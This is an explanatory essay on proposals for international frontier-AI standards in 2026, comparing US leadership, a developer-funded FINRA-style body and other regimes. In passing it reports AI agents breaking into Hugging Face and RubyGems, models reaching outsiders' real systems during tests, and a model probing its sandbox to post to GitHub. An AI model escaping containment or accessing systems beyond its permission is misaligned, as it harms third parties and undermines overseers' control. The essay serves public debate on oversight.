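# Who should lead international AI standards, and can frontier developers bind themselves?

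## The question and the events that raised it

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. During 2026 the heads of leading developers asked governments to agree on international standards for their most capable models, and some of them proposed designs for the oversight bodies. A standard is an agreed specification for measuring, testing, reporting or safeguarding something. It might specify how to score a model's skill at breaking into computer networks, or what a company must record when a model gets out of its test environment. A standard binds only when a law, a contract or a condition of doing business obliges people to follow it. Most of the dispute therefore concerns the whole standards regime, meaning the standards together with the bodies that write them, check compliance and impose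 consequences.

### Who leads, and whether the rules hold

The request took its best-known form on 17 June 2026, when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrialised democracies, met AI executives over a working lunch at Evian in the French Alps. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an OpenAI official as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke first among the executives. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told the room. The session was closed to the press, and The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) takes the quotation from excerpts that OpenAI released. Altman later added that no single lab should make the decisions, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

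It is less clear what the lunch produced. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a US-led forum in which democracies would work towards common standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Lehane also said that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the financial crisis and Carney once chaired. Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, whose chief executive had earlier suggested the idea, and the other companies at the lunch did not immediately respond when Axios asked what they had discussed. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted a US-led forum, but little that anyone else had agreed to one.

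Altman's appeal combines the question of who should lead an international standards regime with the question of whether the companies under it can design rules that actually bind them. These are easier to handle separately, since answering one leaves the other open. The United States could lead a forum whose standards the companies drafted and nobody enforced. Developers could also, at least in principle, found a private body with contract penalties so severe that no member would break the rules, even with no government in the lead. "Do not cede your responsibilities" is advice about leadership and doesn't address who drafts the rules, so a government could follow it and still cede more responsibility than it realizes by adopting rules a developer wrote.

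To bind itself, a company must make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can expect it to keep because breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it. Developers already publish promises in safety frameworks, their own policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. However, the company that writes such a policy can also rewrite it. Holding the company to its policy takes an accountability mechanism, an arrangement by which the developer must explain its conduct to someone who can both judge it and impose a consequence.

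Other industries have tried to impose penalties privately through self-regulatory organisations, which are industry-funded bodies that make and enforce rules for their members, sometimes under a government regulator. American brokers answer to one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The persistent worry about these bodies is capture, in which a rule-maker or checker comes to serve the firms it oversees. Public regulators can be captured too.

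### Five tasks inside one regime

"Leading" is also too broad, because a regime involves at least five tasks that different bodies could handle: writing standards, testing models, auditing companies, punishing breaches and deciding who takes part.

Writing standards is only partly engineering. Specialists can specify how to test a model for cyberattack skills so that two laboratories get the same score. Deciding which score makes a model too dangerous to release is a judgement about acceptable risk. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* treats who makes that judgement as the more basic dispute underlying the division of labour.

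Testing examines a model, for example to see whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software or whether it tries to evade its monitors. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Auditing examines whether the company ran the tests it promised, acted on bad results and told anyone about them. A model can pass every test while its developer neglects its own safety framework. Under some proposals, the auditor would be an independent verification organisation, an outside body approved under a public scheme to assess developers' safety practices. Others rely on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee and who could both test and audit.

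Biometric Update observes that a technical specification can set what evidence an AI agent must leave behind, but not who must comply, who inspects, or what penalty follows a failure. Enforcement therefore has to come from outside the standard. A private body can expel a member or enforce a contract, which may or may not be a serious penalty, but fines and licences require a state.

Deciding who takes part covers which countries get a vote, which companies must join, and who may use the models. In June 2026 the US government decided the last of these alone when it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Parliamentarians for Global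 Action, a cross-party network of legislators, points out that countries without large AI companies are putting these models into public services and critical infrastructure with no say in how developers build or release them.

### One rule in several hands

An incident-reporting rule shows how the tasks can be separated. All four people who briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September asked for some form of reporting or disclosure, but each asked for something different, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting one. Altman wanted rapid and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments,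 infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. He suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the complete logs of what an AI agent did.

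The four versions differ on what triggers a report and who can read it. If an agent escaped a test and accessed a third party's server without doing any damage, the incident would probably fall below Amodei's threshold, while Delangue's rule would let outsiders read the entire log. A developer could comply with one version and violate another, so the definition has to be written before it can be enforced.

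Each task could go to whoever is best placed to do it. A technical body could write the definition and the reporting form. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already has a study group working on security standards for AI agents. An evaluator with access to the model could rerun the incident to find out whether the model's behaviour or a badly configured test environment caused it. In the cases that Anthropic reported, a configuration error had given the systems internet access. An auditor would search the company's logs for unreported incidents, and a national regulator, whose decisions courts can enforce, would fine a company that hid one. States would decide who receives the reports, by treaty or bilaterally. Before their leaders met in September, the United States and China discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according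 to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

The auditor is the most essential part of such a rule. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own test, the company may be the only party that knows. Jean-Noël Barrot (2026), the French foreign minister, who convened the Council meeting, says in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* that it would be naive to suppose that governments know of every incident. Even with a reporting duty, without someone who can open the logs, governments would learn only of the incidents that companies choose to disclose or that victims happen to notice.

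### How the question reached the Security Council

The events run from voluntary promises in 2023 to deadlines, still voluntary, at the end of 2026.

- July and September 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted eight non-binding rules on safety, security and public trust, which Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) summarises. Eight more companies joined in September, and White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".
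- May 2024: At an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework.
- 17 June 2026: G7 leaders and AI executives met at Evian, days after Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", as WOKV reported.
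- July to September 2026: The companies put their ideas on paper. Altman's proposal for an international forum had appeared by 2 July, when SiliconANGLE (2026) described enforcement as its open question; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed on 14 July, Amodei on 12 September and OpenAI on 21 September, and the designs under discussion came to include a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that developers would found and fund.
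- Summer 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outsiders' real systems during tests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- 23 September 2026: France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Bengio briefed it.
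- 3 December 2026: Officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a non-binding agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, in the words that CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes.

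The order of these events matters for how to read the companies' motives. Barrot dates the Hugging Face break-in to 9–13 July, after Altman's appeal at Evian and his written proposal, so it cannot have prompted the original request. The RubyGems incident came in May, before Evian, so the dates alone do not rule it out as a prompt. Together, the incidents surely help to explain why a month of warnings in September drew so much attention.

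They also gave Bengio the basis for his criticism. He told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected the usual explanation for why no single company slows down, which is that its rivals would overtake it. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Stanciuc quotes him as saying. An outside authority would help companies trapped by competition, because it would hold all of them to the same rule. But if they race by choice, as Bengio holds, they could already have bound themselves to limits, and their request for governments to act looks less like an attempt to escape a trap.

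The governments at the meeting did not agree on who should lead. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and Barrot called for an international framework of regulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador, wanted stronger regulatory frameworks and more cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that bodies like it should share best practices and help countries build their own capacity rather than "establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Two days before the meeting, Finland and Norway had launched a call for common standards, independent evaluation and a possible new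 international institution. Twenty-two leaders signed it, but the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not.

An essay in IPS Journal complains that Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry and that nobody from civil society addressed the Council. The complaint is fair but incomplete. Delangue spoke as the head of a company that another company's agents had attacked, so his position differed from Altman's and Amodei's.

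### Five positions

These exchanges produced five answers to the question of who should lead. The table simplifies each one, and real proposals mix them. The American government fits in two rows because its officials discussed a US-led effort on standards at Evian, and three months later Kratsios argued against a global scheme. These positions are compatible if the government means to lead a group of willing countries and refuse any authority above itself. The enforcement column is the least settled. Supporters of an intergovernmental agency, in particular, have yet to decide whether it would have its own powers or leave penalties to national governments.

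| Who should lead | Who would write the standards | Who would check | Who would enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | A US-led forum of democratic governments, with companies contributing | CAISI and partner governments' testing bodies | Washington, chiefly through its control over access to American models |
| The developers | A standards body that developers found and fund | The body's own staff, or assessors it appoints | The body, through contracts and expulsion, perhaps with a government regulator behind it |
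| Public regulators | Legislatures and the agencies they empower | Independent verification organisations or other government-approved auditors | Regulators and courts, under binding law |
| An intergovernmental agency | Member states, with technical bodies drafting the detail | The agency's inspectors, or evaluators it recognises | Member states, or the agency itself if a treaty gives it the power |
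| No central authority | Each government and company for itself, sharing best practices | National bodies, and auditors whom the companies hire | National authorities and courts under existing law, and customers who can go elsewhere |

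## The case for leadership by the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic both want the United States to convene the countries that will set standards for frontier AI. But they have described different arrangements, and OpenAI's design changed several times during 2026. The proposals differ on whether China should be included, what a country gains by joining, and how much power the body would have over developers.

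### How OpenAI's proposal changed

Altman first argued for American leadership as a defence against authoritarian states. In 2024 he warned that such governments would use AI to stay in power and threaten others. Fortune (2024) reported that he called for a US-led coalition that would protect its technical lead, set policy on export controls and establish norms for developing AI.

By February 2026, at a summit in India, he was asking for "something like the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites under treaties. Hours later, Lehane described a much looser arrangement. National AI safety institutes, which test models and advise governments, would gradually converge on a standard shared by democratic countries, according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*. OpenAI's later versions also cite a strong institution as a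 precedent but propose a weaker one.

On 13 May, hours before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, China's president, in Beijing, Lehane extended the proposed membership to include China. He told reporters that OpenAI would support such a body under US leadership, and that connecting CAISI with the institutes abroad was one way to build it. White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), so the United States had shown little interest in leading such a body.

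At Evian in June, OpenAI's briefing described a forum "for discussion" that would set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Altman went further in the Financial Times on 1 July. In the passages that SiliconANGLE quotes, he wrote that the forum would also make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", and that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". He also thought it could protect labs from commercial pressure to race unsafely.

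OpenAI's proposal of 21 September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is more technical and concentrates on recursive self-improvement, the company's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their own successors. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous version "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until developers can do so safely. The fear is that people would only nominally supervise research they no longer understood. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company wants an international answer because national rules on evaluation and reporting are diverging, countries acting alone struggle to coordinate, and only a few have much expertise in frontier development.

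According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), CAISI would run the standard-setting with national industry bodies and draw on safety institutes abroad. The standards could specify how to measure the share of a company's research that already runs autonomously, and which automated processes should trigger immediate human review. They could also set a common severity scale for incidents. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the company wants this scale to cover incidents in testing before deployment as well as in the real world.

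OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each national government would decide whether and how to write them into law. A developer could therefore release a model that failed a test written to the international standard, unless a country's law forbade it. OpenAI had proposed a similar limit for the United States in June, when it suggested that CAISI assess the most capable models before release but have no authority to approve or block them, according to longform.social.

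### Whether China belongs inside

At the Evian lunch, Amodei instead called for a coalition led by the United States. So did Hassabis, who separately favoured a US-led standards body, and Carney agreed that the United States could lead the coalition. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, which limits who may use a model and on what conditions. He also wanted them to exclude China from their trade in chips and critical components, and to work together on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. The Next Web takes this account from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the details are less certain than the outline.

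Altman and Amodei would use American technology in nearly opposite ways. Altman offers it as a reward for good conduct, which a rival could in principle earn. Amodei's chip trade, as the sources describe it, excludes China from the start. Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards* blurs this difference by saying that Altman's forum would make AI available to "allies", a narrower group than those who follow the rules.

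The argument for including China is mainly about competition. If Chinese developers remain outside, the forum cannot assure American developers that all their serious rivals face the same limit, and they keep the usual excuse for racing. Altman's precedent, the IAEA, also supports including China, since it began work in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. The two rivals agreed to oversight of a dangerous technology, though this covered civilian uses, which were the easier part.

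A smaller group of governments that trust each other can exchange details of an unpatched software flaw or intelligence about a planned attack, which they would be unlikely to share if China took part. Chips also matter because training frontier models takes huge numbers of them, so a country that cannot buy enough falls behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models to build cheaper rivals with fewer guardrails, as Claims Journal notes.

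That grievance makes OpenAI's May and July proposals awkward to combine. If China joined and followed the rules, it would earn access to the models that OpenAI accuses Chinese companies of copying. In August, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* called China America's "biggest strategic competitor", which suggests that the company doesn't see China as a future customer.

The September version is easier to reconcile with that view, because a country can adopt a way of measuring autonomous research without receiving anybody's model. China isn't among the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI names as a starting point, but nothing in a technical standard would stop China from using it, and the US and Chinese governments were already discussing incident notices. Altman's wording conflicts with Amodei's coalition mainly over shared access to models.

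### Why Washington

The best argument for American leadership is that the US government can compel the leading developers to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and an order from a US department applies to the whole business, including the people and computers that train the models. A French or Japanese regulator can restrict what the same company sells in France or Japan, but has much less control over what it does in a laboratory in California. Any international regime without US support would have to work around this limit.

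Expertise is another reason for the United States to lead. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework lists US government resources that no private company can replicate: classified intelligence, specialists in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing environments. These matter for the tests that people worry about most, such as whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. An evaluator running that test has to know at which steps amateurs usually fail, and cannot publish that information. Few governments have many people with this knowledge.

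Countries want the best models for their hospitals, banks and cyber defences, and most of the suppliers are American. A forum that controlled access to those models could therefore attract members without a treaty. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes a partial precedent from finance. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering, and countries outside the group complied because those that didn't risked a blacklist that hurt them in financial markets.

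OpenAI also argues, in a passage that Mint quotes, that if the United States doesn't lead now, it will watch "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system take hold around it". Such a system would cost OpenAI money because its products are global, but incompatible tests would also make it harder for governments to compare risks.

Together, these arguments make a good case that no regime will work well without the United States. They support US leadership less strongly, because other countries have reason to fear a country that can cut off their access.

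### What the June directive taught allies

The US government used this power five days before the Evian lunch. Its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and covered even the company's foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that an American company had alerted senior officials to a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass reportedly gave access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

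The directive was formally an export control that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The 18-day shutdown that followed cut off Americans too. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to it. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

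The directive's legal basis was uncertain, which matters for any future forum. Commerce relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying those grounds to every foreign person regardless of country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give it the authority over remote access that it now appeared to assume it had. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If a court decided that Commerce lacks this power, Washington would need new legislation before it could reliably offer or withhold access on a forum's behalf.

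Allies responded before any court could rule. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council described the cut-off in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a step towards making such interruptions normal, and urged European states to make control of their technological dependencies a priority. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. In *Mythos Export Controls?*, Kim (2026) reported from South Korea that allies now saw an urgent need for their own capabilities.

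This damages Altman's offer more than a general loss of goodwill would. A reward for following the rules works only if those who follow them can count on receiving it. The allied users who lost Fable 5 had broken no rule. They lost access because of a problem with the model's safeguards and Washington's reaction to it. Prospective members of the forum would want a credible commitment from the United States to prevent a repeat, perhaps with a notice period, published grounds for any suspension and a right of appeal. Such a commitment would limit Washington's emergency powers for the benefit of foreigners. The US government is unlikely to volunteer for that, given that its science adviser told the Security Council he opposed a global regulatory scheme.

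Supporters of American leadership can draw the opposite conclusion from the events of June. Washington identified a danger and acted within hours of deciding to, which no international agency could have done. A working forum might have warned allies or kept their hospitals and banks connected. Leaders at Evian did discuss a "trusted partner" scheme for access to advanced models but disclosed few details, and an EU spokesman said any solution should not discriminate against partners, according to Grenada Chronicle. Carney expressed support for American leadership while the models were still off. A country with no alternative supplier has a strong reason to want a say in the supplier's decisions.

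That reason probably weakens with time. Governments that feel exposed will pay for alternatives, even inferior ones. OpenAI expects the alternatives to improve. Lehane wrote in September that models from around the world, including open models, which anyone can download and run, will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available. The newest American models may well stay ahead, but last year's capability will be enough for many public services, so a forum that relies on access would have less to offer each year.

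### Rules at home

The other doubt is about what rules the United States would offer as leader. The Trump administration revoked its predecessor's AI safeguards and signalled a preference for industry self-governance, as Hindustan Times notes. Its executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review, after industry pressure reportedly delayed and weakened the text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Ten days later the administration issued the Anthropic directive. The government does restrict AI companies, sometimes severely, but it has no published rule that a developer or an ally could read in advance.

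Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, describes the result as a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the officials who run it. (The essay begins by saying that it does not represent OpenAI's views.) It also weakens the claim about expertise. Senior officials fired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his hiring. The rest of the staff reportedly spent much of the crisis over the Mythos models under a stop-work order that barred them even from contacting other agencies. The American government may have the specialists, but it had sidelined CAISI, the office through which OpenAI wants to run international standard-setting.

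OpenAI replies that domestic rules must come first. Its August newsletter says that American leadership abroad "starts with getting our own house in order". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, repeats the point and asks Congress for mandatory national regulation of the few frontier laboratories, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He concedes that these laboratories now "largely set their own rules". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory alignment checks before deployment among his requests, but Lehane's text only describes such a check as one that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model before wider use inside the company.

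The reply is right about the order, as Lehane's favourite analogy, aviation, shows. American aviation law began in 1926, when Congress acted at the request of airline leaders who had decided that their business could not grow without federal oversight. Other countries then had a working system to adopt, and as Lehane pointed out in February, they largely copied the American regulator.

No such federal law existed for AI when OpenAI urged the United States, twelve days after Lehane's article, to start leading abroad. OpenAI can fairly say that engineers can agree on how to measure autonomous research without an act of Congress. But a British or French minister could just as fairly ask why their parliament should make a standard compulsory when the United States, which wrote it and houses the companies it covers, has left it optional.

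### A forum that cannot refuse a release

Altman wrote in July that such a forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", but the incentive he describes, withholding technology from those who break the rules, mostly affects countries and companies that want to use a model. The developer already has the model. To put pressure on the developer, members would have to stop buying from it, or Washington would have to restrict its sales or its training runs. Those powers belong to governments, and in the passages quoted from his article, Altman doesn't say that any government would agree to use them when the forum asked.

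OpenAI's September post offers a better defence. It cites aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. That description is accurate and explains how a body without powers of its own can still matter. In both fields, though, national regulators can say no. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and national banking regulators enforced the Basel III capital rules, as Brookings points out. Amodei takes the analogy further than OpenAI does, preferring rules closer to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator.

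OpenAI's exclusions apply to the international standards and leave governments free to attach licences to them, so a forum of this kind could govern developers indirectly if its members legislated. But OpenAI's June blueprint would deny CAISI the power to block a release in the United States, the most important member. If Washington followed both of OpenAI's recommendations, neither the forum nor CAISI could block a model's release. Brookings warns that a purely technical process would solve the companies' problem of divergent rules while letting governments appear to act. It recommends accepting the companies' offer only if it comes with enforcement and if governments and civil society help write the standards.

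A weaker forum would still have some use. Developers who fear being overtaken have little reliable information about how far their rivals have automated their research. If outsiders measured this the same way at every company, a developer that wanted to slow down could check whether others were slowing down too. This might reduce the pressure to race, provided the figures did not come from the companies themselves, but it would not stop a developer that saw the figures and carried on.

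OpenAI seems to have moved since then towards stronger measures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published by ai-today.org on 1 December, describes a company post by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI. The post proposes limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, with developers showing at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate before they continue. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass it. If an outside body judged the safeguards and could hold a developer back, it would have the kind of approval power that OpenAI ruled out in September. If each developer judged its own safeguards, the threshold would be another company policy.

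## The case for a standards body founded and funded by developers

The most detailed plan for an industry-funded overseer is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In it he asked the United States to set up a Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Developers would supply most of the money and the federal government would oversee the body. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a version with no federal overseer. This is a significant change because FINRA gets nearly all its force from a statute and a supervisor, and an industry cannot give itself either.

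### Hassabis's framework

The Standards Body would decide whom it covers by setting thresholds on a chosen set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its maker as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of the maker's country or whether it let anyone download the model. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Capability is a sensible criterion because a rule based on company size would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. However, whoever picks the benchmarks would control which developers face the tests.

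Frontier Labs would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". The phrase sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. Trump's June order on voluntary government access has the same "up to" wording, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. A review timed to the launch could also come too late to prevent incidents during internal testing. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour of internal testing finding holes in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub.

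The reviewers would test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also test agents for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards, and check some of the developer's practices, such as whether it watermarks AI-generated images and whether the model reasons in text that people can read. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that involved national security. Hassabis expects the tests to be updated perhaps every quarter. AI labs would help develop them at first, but he wants the body eventually to have its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

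The essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry and government would also have seats. He wants substantial funding because top researchers and large-scale testing are expensive.

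Hassabis also wants the voluntary phase to be short. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. But he gives no date and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had met that standard. Bengio objected to this gap, and Kahn quotes him as asking for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies complied. Hassabis is even vaguer about the power to slow development. The body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't specify who would make that judgement or what would happen to a lab that refused.

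### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation, but federal securities law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the American public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join FINRA. About 3,000 firms belong, and they pay fees that depend mainly on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume.

FINRA's examiners inspect each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Between inspections FINRA can demand documents and sworn testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. When its enforcement staff find a violation, they settle with the firm or bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Most expelled firms have to close. A firm that loses can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court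 of appeals.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can amend them itself. It also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably does not let a private body close a business without government review first.

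Even with these powers, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who says that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year it had this power, while SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG's clients may gain from a harsh view of brokers, but it used public records of complaints and regulatory actions, which others can check. FINRA's predecessor had failed more seriously in the 1990s.

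| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public | Developers whose models reach the body's thresholds; voluntary at first |
| Funding | Member fees, under rules that the SEC reviews | Mostly industry; no formula given |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members |
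| Examinations | The firm's conduct, records and finances, on a regular cycle | The model's capabilities and behaviour, before release |
| Access to evidence | Power to demand documents and testimony | What the developer agrees to share |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no US deployment for a model that fails |
| Appeals | Internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified |
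| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government; no agency named |

Unlike FINRA, which examines firms, Hassabis's body would mostly examine models. He would only encourage labs to secure their networks, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. A developer could therefore neglect all three and still release a model that passed the body's tests, even in the mandatory phase.

### How the federal overseer dropped out

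Within days of the essay, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by improvised orders like the June directive. It did not specify who would pay or what the vetting would involve. The SEC's role was also unclear, since its main job is to protect investors and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

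Hassabis's version had unusually broad support. Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn.

The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes it as a public-private body that would supervise the release of models. On 27 August The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that progress had stopped. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk had taken their concerns about an industry-funded regulator to Trump and stalled the plan, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. If that is right, Musk helped to block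 a plan much like the one he had praised in July. The new body would probably have been weaker than FINRA, its model, because Congress made FINRA membership compulsory and a president would struggle to impose the same duty on AI companies without a new law.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or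 early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives the fullest public account of the plan. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, define how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

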